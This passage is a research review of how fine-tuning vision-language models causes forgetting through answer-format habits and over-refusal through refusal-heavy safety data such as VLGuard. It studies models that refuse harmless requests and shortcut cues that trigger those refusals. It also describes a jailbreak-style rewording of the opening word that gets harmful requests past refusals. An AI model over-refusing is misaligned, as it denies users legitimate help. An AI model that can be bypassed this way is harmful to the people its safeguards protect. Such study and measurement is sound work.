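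These results are better evidence for the output-shift explanation than the correlation is, because Zhu and colleagues predicted the effect of freezing the down matrix before they tested it. Training fewer weights may change the model less, but that alone doesn't explain why the loss was so small with the down matrix frozen. That version still trained 3.8 billion weights, compared with 5.7 billion in the full MLPs and about 0.8 billion in self-attention.

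Most of the shift in output probabilities came from the last four or five of the 28 layers. Training only the last five layers taught the model little, while training only the first 23 taught it about as much as training the whole language model and avoided most of the drop after counting.

Zhu and colleagues also tried penalizing the shift directly. Using a method called Learning without Forgetting, they trained the MLPs on the new skill and added a penalty whenever the output probabilities moved away from those of the previous version. After the counting stage, the penalty had raised the benchmark average from 72.2% to 75.3% but lowered counting accuracy from 71.5% to 67.6%. They also applied LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices in place of the full weights, to the MLPs. It ended the sequence with a benchmark average of 72.2%, about the same as ordinary MLP training, but learned the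 five skills less well.

Training only self-attention doesn't always prevent the problem. In LLaVA-NeXT trained this way, counting accuracy was 50.6% after the medical stage and fell to 9.9% after the text-reading stage. Training on clocks then raised it to 54.7%, with no counting examples. This pattern would fit a model that switched from answering in digits to answering in words and back, but Zhu and colleagues did not examine its replies.

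Freezing the entire language model does not prevent the loss either. Training only LLaVA-NeXT's image encoder and connector lowered the benchmark average from 59.8% to 8.2% after the birds and 2.3% after counting, though it recovered to 44.7% after the medical questions. This fits the idea that image vectors work like a prompt, but damage to the encoder's own vision probably explains some of the remaining loss.

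### Format prompts and rewritten labels

A simple remedy is to state the desired answer format in the request. LLaVA-1.5's developers added such instructions to its training questions, and *SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) adopted the approach. A short-answer question ends with "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", and a multiple-choice question asks for the option's letter. In the toy example, the model can then learn to apply the extra 3 in log-odds only when a request includes the instruction.

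The remedy only works if the data also pairs requests that lack that sentence with longer answers. InstructBLIP's developers added prompts asking for the shortest possible answer, but Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that the model learned to ignore them because most of its training answers were short anyway. Zhu and colleagues' counting task had the same weakness. Its prompt asked for only an integer, but every answer in that stage was a count, and the habit of answering with a count still spread to captions.

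Developers can also rewrite the labels. Chen, Liu and colleagues wanted to turn terse labels into full replies but had no pairs of terse and full answers to train on. They created pairs by taking good replies, most of them written by ChatGPT or GPT-4, and shortening them, removing punctuation or adding errors. They then trained a VLM, Polite Flamingo, on 255,000 examples to recover the original reply from the spoiled version. Polite Flamingo produced 1.17 million rewritten answers from 37 image datasets, and 0.97 million remained after filters removed those with changed meanings or invented details.

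Clever Flamingo, a model trained on the rewritten data, beat InstructBLIP in tests of human preference and on detailed captions, but lost to it on questions about images. InstructBLIP had a larger image encoder and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriting.

Rewritten labels can also become uniform. For an earlier dataset, M3IT, ChatGPT expanded short answers by following a single worked example. According to Chen, Liu and colleagues, 96% of the rewritten answers in one part of the dataset gave a reason followed by "so the answer is" and the answer. A model trained on that part would probably learn to write longer replies, but nearly all in the same pattern.

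Chen, Cong and colleagues instead converted a small share of each dataset into four other styles, chosen from yes-or-no, multiple-choice, short answer, brief explanation and detailed explanation, without changing the total number of examples. For example, a question about the colour of a car might become a yes-or-no question about whether a proposed colour is correct. Converting 10% of the data raised average final accuracy over eight tasks from 41.59% to 46.93%, and converting 80% did no better, at 46.85%. This agrees with the toy example, where a modest share of other answers is enough to make the distinction worth learning.

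### Can format bias lower multiple-choice scores?

Learning to answer briefly should do a model little harm on a test that asks for a single letter, although it might stop the model from reasoning before it answers. Brevity therefore doesn't readily explain Llama 3's loss on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test. Other format habits can lower scores much more, because the scoring program usually accepts only one form of answer.

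A change in capitalization alone can lower a model's score on an earlier task. *SAME* (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight tasks in sequence, beginning with ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The ScienceQA score dropped sharply after the second task, TextVQA, which has mostly lowercase labels. Of the answers that were correct in substance, the scoring program marked 70.6% wrong only because the model had written "a" where the test required "A". The score rose after the third task, ImageNet, which has capitalized labels such as "Golden retriever", and fell again after VizWiz, which has mostly lowercase answers. A scoring rule that ignored capitalization would have removed much of this apparent forgetting.

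Chen, Cong and colleagues used the same eight tasks and measured accuracy on ScienceQA at the end. Accuracy was 2.95%, far worse than guessing, after ordinary training of the full model, but 74.50% when they converted 20% of the training examples to other styles. The later datasets contain no science lessons, so the converted examples are very unlikely to have retaught the subject, but they did keep the model in practice at answering with a letter.

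Zhu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-VL allow a more demanding test, because the first two skills had different answer formats. If format matters, training on letter answers should hurt benchmarks that require words or numbers, and training on counts should hurt those that require letters. The table gives the scores from training the whole language model.

| Benchmark | Usual answer | Before | After birds (letters) | After counting (numbers) | After medical questions | After text reading |
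|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | Letter | 82.9 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 75.6 |
| MMStar | Letter | 62.6 | 59.7 | 0.0 | 33.9 | 52.4 |
| ScienceQA | Letter | 76.7 | 77.6 | 0.0 | 39.5 | 69.9 |
| SeedBench | Letter | 74.1 | 71.7 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 61.8 |
| ChartQA | Word or number | 83.2 | 41.9 | 49.1 | 67.0 | 65.1 |
| DocVQA | Word or number | 94.4 | 49.6 | 23.4 | 76.3 | 89.9 |
| InfoVQA | Word or number | 80.3 | 41.6 | 28.5 | 60.8 | 74.5 |

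Both predictions hold. Training on birds lowered scores by about 40 points on each of the three free-answer benchmarks and by at most 5.5 points on the letter-answer benchmarks. Training on counting then reduced scores on all four letter-answer benchmarks to zero, while the score on ChartQA, where many answers are numbers, went up. A model that had forgotten everything but still picked letters at random would score about 25% on questions with four options. A score of zero therefore means that the model had almost entirely stopped giving letters the scoring program could accept, and it does not show how much the model still knew.

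This is an extreme case. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high for Qwen2.5-VL as for LLaVA-OneVision, and its counting score fell from 55.8% before the counting stage to 47.0% after it. So either the training damaged more than the form of the answers, or the new form didn't suit the counting test either.

LLaVA-OneVision's losses were smaller and less regular. When Zhu and colleagues trained the whole model on counting, AI2D fell from 81.4% to 57.9%, but SeedBench fell only from 72.6% to 71.7%, although both benchmarks require a letter as the answer. A general inability to give letters would have lowered both substantially. AI2D recovered to 80.4% after training on the medical questions, so most of its loss was reversible. The habit of counting may affect only certain kinds of question, such as those about labelled diagrams.

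Chen, Cong and colleagues' experiment also gives a rough idea of how much of a loss is due to format when the tasks vary. With full training, a task's score fell by an average of 30.42 points between when the model learned it and the end of the sequence. Converting 20% of the examples cut this drop by about half, to 15.44 points. With LoRA, the conversion cut it by less than a third, from 28.62 points to 20.26. Some of the remaining loss is also due to format rather than forgetting, because the five styles don't cover every format. For example, one of the eight tasks asks for the coordinates of a box around an object, and its final score under full training was 0.00% both with and without the conversion.

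## How refusal-heavy safety data makes models decline harmless images

A model can learn to refuse by habit, just as it can learn to give one-word answers. If most answers in a safety dataset begin with an apology, the model may learn to apologize when someone asks about a harmless photograph. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLGuard, the dataset researchers have studied most closely for this problem, and reported that it made VLMs much safer with little or no loss of helpfulness. Later tests on newer models found large losses in some cases.

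### What VLGuard contains

VLGuard was meant to repair a side effect of visual instruction tuning, which left models less likely to refuse harmful questions. On XSTest, a text-only test, Vicuna-7B failed to refuse 9.5% of harmful questions, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on it, failed to refuse 26.5%. Zong and colleagues found some harmful examples in LLaVA's training data, but retraining without them lowered LLaVA's rate only to 22.5%.

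The training set has 2,000 images, about half of them harmful. The images come from collections of private photographs, hateful and political memes, dangerous objects and misleading advertisements. Each harmful image has one request, which the model should decline, and each harmless image has two requests, one harmless and one harmful. This gives about 2,000 unsafe examples and 1,000 harmless ones. GPT-4V wrote both the requests and the answers.

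The refusals for harmful images are longer than one might expect, averaging between 64 and 94 words depending on the category. The prompt told GPT-4V to reject the request and explain why in 100 to 200 words. But in the example that Zong and colleagues print, the apology comes before the explanation. A VLM writes from left to right, so a model trained on such answers commits to refusing before it has written anything about the picture.

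One training recipe, called post-hoc, trains a finished VLM on VLGuard plus 5,000 general examples from the model's original training data. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this took less than an hour on two GPUs. The other, called mixed, adds VLGuard to the full visual instruction tuning data, where it makes up about 0.3% of the total, and repeats that whole stage of training.

The recipes differ greatly in how common refusals are. Suppose that a model had no idea which requests to decline and could only pick one probability p of refusing. If a share q of the training answers are refusals, its average loss on that choice is

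$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when p = q. With VLGuard alone, q is about two thirds. The 5,000 general examples reduce it to a quarter, and in the mixed recipe it is well below 1%. A real model can tell many harmful requests from harmless ones, but for a request it can't place, training pulls it towards something like this base rate.

### The evidence for "almost no cost"

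After the post-hoc recipe, LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse 0.23% of the requests about harmful images in VLGuard's test set, down from 72.62%. On FigStep, a test that presents harmful requests as text inside a picture, the attack success rate fell from 90.40% to zero.

Safety training hardly changed general benchmark scores. LLaVA-1.5-13B went from 44.72% to 44.75% on MMLU, from 71.64% to 70.80% on ScienceQA and from 57.50% to 57.55% on VizWiz, a set of everyday questions about photographs. MiniGPT-v2, another VLM, gained 1.4 points on average over four tests. Three human judges compared answers to 30 harmless requests from before and after safety training, and preferred the safety-trained model's answers in 42% to 55% of comparisons, depending on the model and recipe. With only 30 requests, the margin of error is roughly 18 points either way, so the comparison can't rule out a moderate loss.

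The paper reports one clear drawback. XSTest includes 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B answered them without refusing, along with its average score on ScienceQA and VizWiz.

| Training after the original LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmless XSTest questions answered (%) | Image benchmark average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.20 | 61.42 |
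| VLGuard alone | 41.60 | 61.57 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA examples | 80.80 | 62.84 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 text-only examples | 81.10 | 61.48 |

Training on VLGuard alone made the model refuse more than half of the harmless questions, but its scores on the image benchmarks did not reflect this. Adding general data eliminated most of these extra refusals, and text-only examples worked as well as examples with images. Even with the recommended recipe, the refusal rate on harmless questions was about 10 percentage points higher than before. Whether this counts as a loss depends on the starting model, because Vicuna-7B had answered only 74.0% of the harmless questions.

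Zong and colleagues also varied the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000 while keeping the 5,000 general examples fixed. A small number was enough to make the model decline straightforward harmful requests, and larger numbers made the refusals harder to bypass. The model still answered most of the harmless XSTest questions. Adding refusals to the data therefore doesn't necessarily cause more over-refusal, at least while general examples outnumber them. This experiment didn't measure performance on general image benchmarks.

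### Larger losses on newer models

Ding and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested VLGuard on three VLMs and later added a fourth, MiMo-VL-7B, which reasons at length before answering. They compared VLGuard with text-only safety data made up of 2,000 harmful requests with safe replies and 1,000 harmless requests. They paired each of these text examples with an uninformative, all-black image.

After post-hoc VLGuard training, Qwen2-VL-7B dropped 9.44 points on MMMU, 7.06 points on MMStar (from 58.53% to 51.47%) and 17.11 points on the multi-image part of MMT-Bench (from 62.90% to 45.79%). The table gives the change in points for every model.

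| Model | Safety training | MMStar | MMMU | MMT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Text-only | −1.92 | −0.32 | −4.11 | −2.12 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VLGuard, post-hoc | −3.07 | −3.44 | −5.50 | −4.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VLGuard, mixed | −2.40 | −3.22 | −13.11 | −6.24 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Text-only | −1.60 | −1.33 | −0.07 | −1.00 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | VLGuard, post-hoc | −7.06 | −9.44 | −17.11 | −11.20 |
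| InternVL2.5-8B | Text-only | −2.40 | −0.33 | −1.56 | −1.43 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | VLGuard, post-hoc | −1.14 | −1.66 | −2.02 | −1.61 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | Text-only | −1.67 | −2.22 | −1.63 | −1.84 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | VLGuard, post-hoc | −20.73 | −17.77 | −20.53 | −19.68 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that text-only data does less harm to general ability, and they report an average loss of only 1%. That matches the result for Qwen2-VL, but the average loss over their first three models is 1.5 points. The advantage over VLGuard also varies widely, from 0.2 points for InternVL2.5 to about 10 for Qwen2-VL and 18 for MiMo-VL.

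Neither dataset had the written-out reasoning that MiMo-VL expects, so Ding and colleagues had another VLM write a thought process for each example and attached the original answer to it. Imitating another model's reasoning could itself do damage, which complicates the MiMo-VL result. But they converted the text-only data in the same way, and MiMo-VL lost less than 2 points when trained on it.

They also point out that VLGuard's losses grow as the questions involve more images. MMStar uses one image per question, MMMU uses one or more, and this part of MMT-Bench uses several. The losses increase in that order for the first three models, but MiMo-VL lost about as much on MMStar as on MMT-Bench. The benchmarks also differ in subject, difficulty and question style, so any of these could be responsible. A better test would ask the same questions with different numbers of images.

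### A second measurement of the same models

Ding and colleagues used versions of Qwen2-VL already trained on each dataset, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had released in *VLSBench*. *VLSBench* also reports scores for the same two kinds of training, but its point changes are quite different from those Ding and colleagues found.

| Benchmark | VLGuard, Ding and colleagues | VLGuard, Hu and colleagues | Text-only, Ding and colleagues | Text-only, Hu and colleagues |
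|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | −7.06 | −7.00 | −1.60 | −6.52 |
| MMMU | −9.44 | −3.11 | −1.33 | −6.33 |

In Hu and colleagues' results, text-only training lowered Qwen2-VL's MMMU score more than VLGuard did, and its MMStar score almost as much. If the released models are the ones they scored, most of the disagreement between the teams' results must come from how each team prompted the models or read their answers. The advantage of text-only data on these benchmarks is therefore uncertain.

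The capability loss is clearer on MM-Vet, which uses open-ended questions graded by a GPT model. Qwen2-VL scored 53.76 before safety training, 46.51 after text-only training and 30.27 after training on VLGuard. A model that has learned to refuse may be more likely to do so when it can write freely than when it has to pick a multiple-choice answer.

Text-only data also has a safety weakness. Hu and colleagues found that in most existing image safety tests, the written request alone reveals the danger. They had a safety classifier judge each request with and without its picture, and in all four datasets fewer than 1% of the examples were harmful only when the picture was present. A model can pass such tests by reading the text alone, but not MSSBench, where the danger depends on the picture. After text-only training, Qwen2-VL responded appropriately in only 3.83% of the benchmark's unsafe situations.

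### Why the results differ from the original claim

Zong and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, which were much weaker than Qwen2-VL. The choice of model matters, because Hu and colleagues found that VLGuard lowered Qwen2-VL's scores on MMMU and MMStar but left LLaVA-1.5's level or slightly higher. A stronger model has more capability to lose, but that can't fully explain the difference, because InternVL2.5 was stronger still on both benchmarks and lost very little. Ding and colleagues trained InternVL2.5 at half the learning rate that Zong and colleagues used for LLaVA, so gentler training might partly explain why it lost so little.

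The measured loss also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The general scores behind the "almost no cost" claim come from two text tests and two tests with at most one picture per question. Ding and colleagues used harder image questions, many with several pictures, and even LLaVA-1.5-13B lost 4 points on these after post-hoc training.

Ding and colleagues also used a smaller amount of general data. They describe their post-hoc training set as VLGuard alone, without the additional 5,000 examples, so refusals made up two thirds of the answers rather than a quarter. The XSTest results show how much leaving out these examples can affect over-refusal, but in the same experiment it made almost no difference to LLaVA's scores on ScienceQA and VizWiz.

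The mixed recipe's results are also hard to explain by general data alone. The recipe includes all of LLaVA's original training examples, yet Ding and colleagues measured a larger loss from it than from post-hoc training, mostly because of a 13-point drop on MMT-Bench. The drop might have little to do with safety data, since the mixed recipe repeats a whole training stage and no two runs give quite the same model. Repeating the stage without VLGuard would test this, but Ding and colleagues don't report doing so.

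No one has varied the model, the benchmarks and the general data one at a time. The original claim holds up reasonably well for LLaVA-1.5 on the tests Zong and colleagues chose, but it doesn't extend to vision-language models in general.

### Refusing a blank picture

Most of the wrong answers from VLGuard-trained models began with "I'm sorry", so Ding and colleagues suspected that VLGuard's uniform refusals had made the models more likely to refuse when a request came with an image, whatever it showed. To test this, they took harmless requests from MSSBench and gave the models each one in three ways: with its own harmless picture, with a plain white picture and with no picture. The table shows how often the models refused.

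| Input | Qwen2-VL-7B (%) | InternVL2.5-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Request with related picture | 32.57 | 42.50 |
| Request with white picture | 42.15 | 48.65 |
| Request alone | 17.62 | 37.95 |

Adding a plain white picture to a request raised Qwen2-VL's refusal rate by 24.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the presence of an image encourages refusal, whatever it shows. The related picture led to fewer refusals than the white one, perhaps because recognizable, harmless content signals that the request is safe or because a blank image is unusual.

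The case is weaker for InternVL2.5. It refused 38% of the requests with no picture, and adding the white picture raised that by only 10.7 percentage points. Most of its over-refusal must therefore have another source, probably the text. Ding and colleagues don't give results for the original models in this test. Before safety training, both models gave acceptable answers to more than 99% of the safe requests with their own pictures, so frequent refusals of those requests are certainly new. But a blank picture might have caused some confusion even before the training.

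Models trained on VLGuard did much better on MSSBench's unsafe situations. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on these rose from 4.98% to 62.07%, but its accuracy on safe situations fell from 99.23% to 64.37%. Ding and colleagues attribute the gain to the models refusing more in general rather than recognizing the danger. That is mostly right but slightly too harsh, because both Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5 distinguished between safe and unsafe pictures to some extent. If a model refused the same share of requests regardless of the picture, its two accuracies would add up to about 100%. Qwen2-VL's add up to 126% and InternVL2.5's to 124%.

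Frequent refusals in conversation do not always lead to low benchmark scores. On MOSSBench, whose 300 requests are all harmless, InternVL2.5's refusal rate rose from 5.67% to 87.33% after VLGuard training, and to 26.67% after text-only training. Yet its average score across the three general benchmarks fell by less than 2 points after VLGuard training. MiMo-VL, by contrast, kept 78.67% accuracy on MSSBench's safe situations, well above InternVL2.5's 63.33%, but lost almost 20 points on the general benchmarks. Evidently, a model can over-refuse risky-sounding requests without refusing many exam questions, and vice versa.

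An experiment by Ding and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the wording of the refusals matters. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in their Multi-Image Safety dataset to begin with "I'm sorry" and left the inputs unchanged. InternVL2.5's accuracy on safe MSSBench situations was 43.67% after training on the rewritten answers and 87.67% after training on the original ones. It is less certain how much of the benchmark losses refusals can explain, because Ding and colleagues don't report how many of the failed answers were apologies.

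### Refusals that depend on the opening word

InternVL2.5's refusals without a picture suggest that text alone can trigger them. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) traced one such cue to the first word of VLGuard's requests. One common question word opens more than 80% of the harmless requests, while "share" opens only harmful ones. The first word has little to do with whether a request is dangerous, but a model can lower its training loss by relying on this spurious correlation.

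To test whether models had learned this shortcut, they reworded harmless requests from VLGuard's test set to begin with "Share". For example, "What does this picture show?" might become "Share what is in this picture." The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that each version of LLaVA-1.5-7B refused.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLGuard, original wording | VLGuard, reworded | SPA-VL, original wording | SPA-VL, reworded |
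|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.36 | 0.36 | 14.72 | 9.81 |
| VLGuard, mixed | 4.48 | 91.76 | 68.68 | 98.87 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 2.69 | 90.83 | 60.38 | 100.00 |

Before safety training, the rewording had no effect on VLGuard refusals, so the new requests weren't inherently more suspicious. After VLGuard training, the same rewording made the model refuse about nine in ten requests. Refusals by the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B rose similarly, from 4.84% to 92.63%, under the mixed recipe.

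The SPA-VL results may be more worrying because they don't depend on any rewording. Training on VLGuard raised refusals of harmless requests in SPA-VL, a separate safety dataset, from about 15% to more than 60%. Some of these requests touch on sensitive subjects, so people might disagree about which are harmless. Still, refusals were much lower on VLGuard's own test set. That test set came from the same image collections and GPT-4V procedure as the training data, so a shortcut that works on one will usually work on the other. A low refusal rate on it is therefore weak evidence of how the model treats requests that someone else wrote.

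The shortcut also weakens safety. When Chen, Yao and colleagues gave harmful requests an opening typical of harmless ones, models that had refused almost all of them often complied. With three rewordings per request, the attack success rate for the mixed LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 0.23% to 54.98%. The same model was also too cautious with some harmless requests, and it would be hard to explain both results if training had made it more careful overall.

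They also replaced individual words with a blank token and measured the probability of a refusal. Blanking out "Share" in a harmless request made refusal less likely, and blanking out the typical harmless opening in a harmful request made it much more likely. This supports the idea that the opening word itself affects the decision, since the rest of the request stayed the same. It doesn't show that opening words are the only cue, or that they caused the refusals that Ding and colleagues saw, since that study used different models and did not vary the wording.

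### Unlearning in place of refusals

Chen, Yao and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by not training on refusals at all. Both ordinary safety training and their alternative minimize a sum of two losses:

$$\ell_u(\theta; D_u) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here D_u is a set of unsafe examples, D_r is a set of harmless examples that protects general ability, and γ sets the balance between them. The first term rewards the model for reproducing the dataset's refusals in ordinary safety fine-tuning, but for losing its ability to process unsafe material in machine unlearning. With unlearning, the model therefore has no standard answer to associate with an opening word.

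They tested two forms of unlearning. The first, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representation of unsafe inputs:

$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v \rVert^2$$

M_θ(x) is the activation in a middle layer for unsafe input x, v is a random vector and c sets its size. As the loss falls, that layer's activations for unsafe inputs become close to noise, so later layers receive little usable information. The second form, NPO, resembles DPO but uses only the worse answer of each pair. It lowers the model's probability of producing unsafe material relative to a frozen copy of the starting model.

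Both methods made LLaVA-1.5-7B much less sensitive to wording. After RMU, the model refused 1.25% of VLGuard's harmless requests in their original wording and 7.56% when they began with "Share". On SPA-VL, it refused 18.11% of harmless requests in their original wording and 19.24% when they were reworded. Both SPA-VL rates were higher than before any safety training (14.72% and 9.81%) but far lower than after ordinary training on VLGuard. Reworded harmful requests succeeded 10.18% of the time, compared with 54.98% for the model trained with the mixed recipe.

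Unlearning reduced general ability slightly, while ordinary safety training did not. Averaged over four sets of image questions, accuracy was 64.1% for the original model, 64.3% after ordinary safety training on mixed VLGuard data, and 63.3% and 62.9% after unlearning with NPO and RMU. Unlearning can also do much more damage. When Hu and colleagues tried an earlier text-only version on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model began to repeat itself and scored zero on MM-Vet. Chen, Yao and colleagues also found that applying unlearning objectives directly to VLMs often made training unstable, which they prevented by adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the harmless examples.

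A low refusal rate after unlearning doesn't necessarily mean the model responds well. After RMU, the model refused only 4.75% of VLGuard's harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 93.96%. Such answers prevent harm but give the user no warning or explanation. The over-refusal test counts only refusals, so it would miss an irrelevant answer to a harmless request. The scores on image questions suggest that irrelevant answers are uncommon in ordinary use, but they may be more frequent for harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. These unlearning results all come from LLaVA-1.5, which lost little general ability from training on VLGuard, so it isn't known whether unlearning would prevent the much larger losses in Qwen2-VL or MiMo-VL.

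## What harder inputs and reasoned labels change

A developer can also keep the images and requests in VLGuard's unsafe examples and change only the answers. Ding and colleagues gave the 2,000 unsafe examples to InternVL2.5-78B, a much larger VLM, and prompted it to work out why each one was unsafe before giving a safe response. The new answers are reasoned labels, which discuss the image and explain the risk before responding, whereas most of the old ones began with an apology. They left the 1,000 harmless examples unchanged.

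### New answers to the same requests

The table gives the change from the starting model in points, first with VLGuard's original refusals and then with reasoned labels.

| Model | MMStar | MMMU | MMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −7.06 → −1.00 | −9.44 → −6.33 | −17.11 → −1.15 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −1.14 → −0.87 | −1.66 → −1.44 | −2.02 → −1.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | −3.07 → −1.66 | −3.44 → −0.78 | −5.50 → −3.01 |
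| MiMo-VL-7B | −20.73 → −3.27 | −17.77 → −3.66 | −20.53 → −2.97 |

Reasoned labels reduced the loss in all 12 comparisons, although no score fully returned to its starting level. The improvement was largest where refusals had done the most damage. Qwen2-VL recovered 15.96 of the 17.11 points it had lost on MMT-Bench, and MiMo-VL recovered at least 14 points on every test. Since the inputs were the same, most of the damage to these two models probably came from the answers rather than the pictures or subject matter.

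Qwen2-VL's MMMU score is the exception, recovering only 3.11 of the 9.44 points it lost. Apologies may have caused most of the model's failures on MMT-Bench, while on MMMU, which requires university-level knowledge, the training may also have weakened its underlying ability. But the other models don't show this pattern. LLaVA-1.5 recovered a larger share of its loss on MMMU than on the other two tests, and MiMo-VL recovered about 80% to 85% on all three.

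The training settings are a more likely explanation. Ding and colleagues trained the relabelled Qwen2-VL themselves but downloaded the refusal-trained one, so the two may differ in more than their labels. They also trained Qwen2-VL at twice the learning rate they used for InternVL2.5, so each update changed the weights more. When they trained Qwen2-VL on a different safety dataset at a fifth of the higher rate, its MMMU score rose slightly, to 51.22%. The different dataset could also explain this result, but the result is still a reason not to treat the remaining 6.33 points as lost knowledge. The original loss is also uncertain, because Hu and colleagues measured a much smaller one.

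The comparison is cleaner for InternVL2.5, because both versions were trained with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. Reasoned labels raised its scores on the three exam-question benchmarks by only 0.2 to 1.0 points, but they reduced over-refusal much more, and its accuracy on MSSBench's safe situations rose from 63.33% to 88.33%.

With reasoned labels, InternVL2.5's accuracy on MSSBench's safe situations rose, but its accuracy on unsafe situations fell from 60.33% to 35.44%. The two accuracies add up to about 124% with either set of labels, so the reasoned labels made the model more willing to help but no better at telling safe situations from unsafe ones. For Qwen2-VL the sum fell from 126% to 114%, and for MiMo-VL it rose from 109% to 126%. The sum is a rough measure, since it can change when a model becomes more or less cautious, but it shows no consistent sign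 that reasoned labels improved the models' judgement.

MiMo-VL's results also suggest that reasoning before a refusal is not enough to prevent capability loss. Every training answer for this model followed a generated thought process, but the model still lost almost 20 points on average when the thoughts ended in VLGuard's usual refusals, compared with 3.3 when they ended in reasoned answers.

### How the Multi-Image Safety data is built

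Ding and colleagues also wanted harder inputs than VLGuard's. Their dataset, Multi-Image Safety (MIS), gives the model two pictures and a request that connects them. For example, pictures of a camera and a bedroom are both harmless, but a question about using the first picture's object in the second picture's room may be about secret filming.

To build the dataset, the researchers first used large models to extract unsafe elements from the images and requests in seven existing safety datasets. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model, then wrote harmful questions that each involved two objects or activities. It replaced their names with phrases such as "object in the first image" and toned down openly dangerous wording. Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, drew the two objects, and InternVL2.5-78B revised the image prompts for a second attempt so that the pictures would fit the question better.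 Finally, human experts and GPT-4o removed pairs that were harmless, meaningless or duplicated, and sorted the rest.

Because of how the pairs were sorted, only the test set contains the most difficult examples, which have neutral text and two pictures that are harmless on their own. A pair went into the training set if its written request still showed dangerous intent, and into the test set if the request read as neutral. The 4,000 or so training examples also require the model to connect two pictures, and in some of them neither picture is unsafe by itself, but the text usually hints at the danger.

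InternVL2.5-78B also wrote the training answers. It was prompted to identify what was in each picture, work out what risk the request created by combining the pictures, and then respond safely. The full training method, MIRage, adds 500 ordinary questions from M4-Instruct, a collection for models that handle several images.

### Separating inputs, labels and general data

Ding and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-8B on several combinations of safety data and general data. The table gives the percentage scores on five benchmarks, including Q-Bench, which tests low-level visual perception. The second column gives the share of harmless examples in the training data. Relabelled VLGuard and the text-only safety set each contain 1,000 harmless examples, so their share is at least a third.

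| Training data | General (%) | Q-Bench | MMStar | MMMU | MuirBench | MMT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 73.1 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 51.4 | 60.7 | 60.47 |
| Text-only safety data | 33 | 71.8 | 60.5 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 59.1 | 58.54 |
| Text-only and 500 general | 43 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 48.4 | 53.3 | 60.2 | 59.08 |
| Relabelled VLGuard | 33 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 52.9 | 45.9 | 59.7 | 58.49 |
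| Relabelled VLGuard and 500 general | 43 | 72.4 | 62.1 | 54.1 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 60.12 |
| Relabelled VLGuard and 5,000 general | 75 | 74.7 | 62.0 | 54.8 | 47.6 | 59.5 | 59.71 |
| MIS | 0 | 72.9 | 62.5 | 54.8 | 51.5 | 61.0 | 60.53 |
| MIS and 500 general (MIRage) | 11 | 73.3 | 63.1 | 55.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 61.30 |

(The paper gives both 5,000 and 6,000 as the size of the largest addition, but only 5,000 fits the stated share of 75%.)

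Training on MIS alone left the average almost unchanged, although MIS contains no harmless examples. With the 500 general examples added, the average was 0.83 points above the starting model's, a gain that sampling error might explain. Training on relabelled VLGuard lowered the average by about 2 points.

More than half of the capability loss from training on relabelled VLGuard comes from MuirBench, the multi-picture test. VLGuard never shows more than one picture per request, so the model may have lost some of its ability to handle several at once. Adding the 500 examples from M4-Instruct brought the MuirBench score back to its starting level. Adding 5,000 examples from other sources recovered less than a third of the loss, though it raised Q-Bench above the starting score. The source of the general examples therefore seems to matter more than their number.

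Ding and colleagues did two more runs, each changing one part of MIRage. One was the run with "I'm sorry" answers that had increased over-refusal. In the other, they replaced the pictures and request with the original written question, which names both objects. The next table shows these runs alongside those above.

| Change in the training data | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
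| MIRage: "I'm sorry" answers replaced by reasoned ones | 59.86 | 61.30 | +1.44 |
| MIRage: written question replaced by two pictures and a request | 60.53 | 61.30 | +0.77 |
| 500 general examples added to MIS | 60.53 | 61.30 | +0.77 |
| 500 general examples added to relabelled VLGuard | 58.49 | 60.12 | +1.63 |
| 500 general examples added to text-only safety data | 58.54 | 59.08 | +0.54 |
| Relabelled VLGuard replaced by MIS, both with 500 general examples | 60.12 | 61.30 | +1.18 |

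All of these changes helped, but none by more than 1.7 points. The comparison of labels is the most convincing, because the inputs and general data stayed the same. Replacing relabelled VLGuard with MIS doesn't isolate the effect of harder inputs, because MIS also has twice as many unsafe examples, uses generated pictures and had two training passes instead of three. The run with written questions isolates that effect better, but besides removing the pictures, it names both objects, which makes the danger easier to recognize.

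The individual scores suggest that these differences are too small to support a ranking. Adding 500 ordinary questions to the text-only safety data lowered the MMMU score by 5.6 points and raised the MuirBench score by 6.0. There is no obvious reason for harmless examples to lower the MMMU score that much, and a change of this size on one test moves the five-test average by more than a point.

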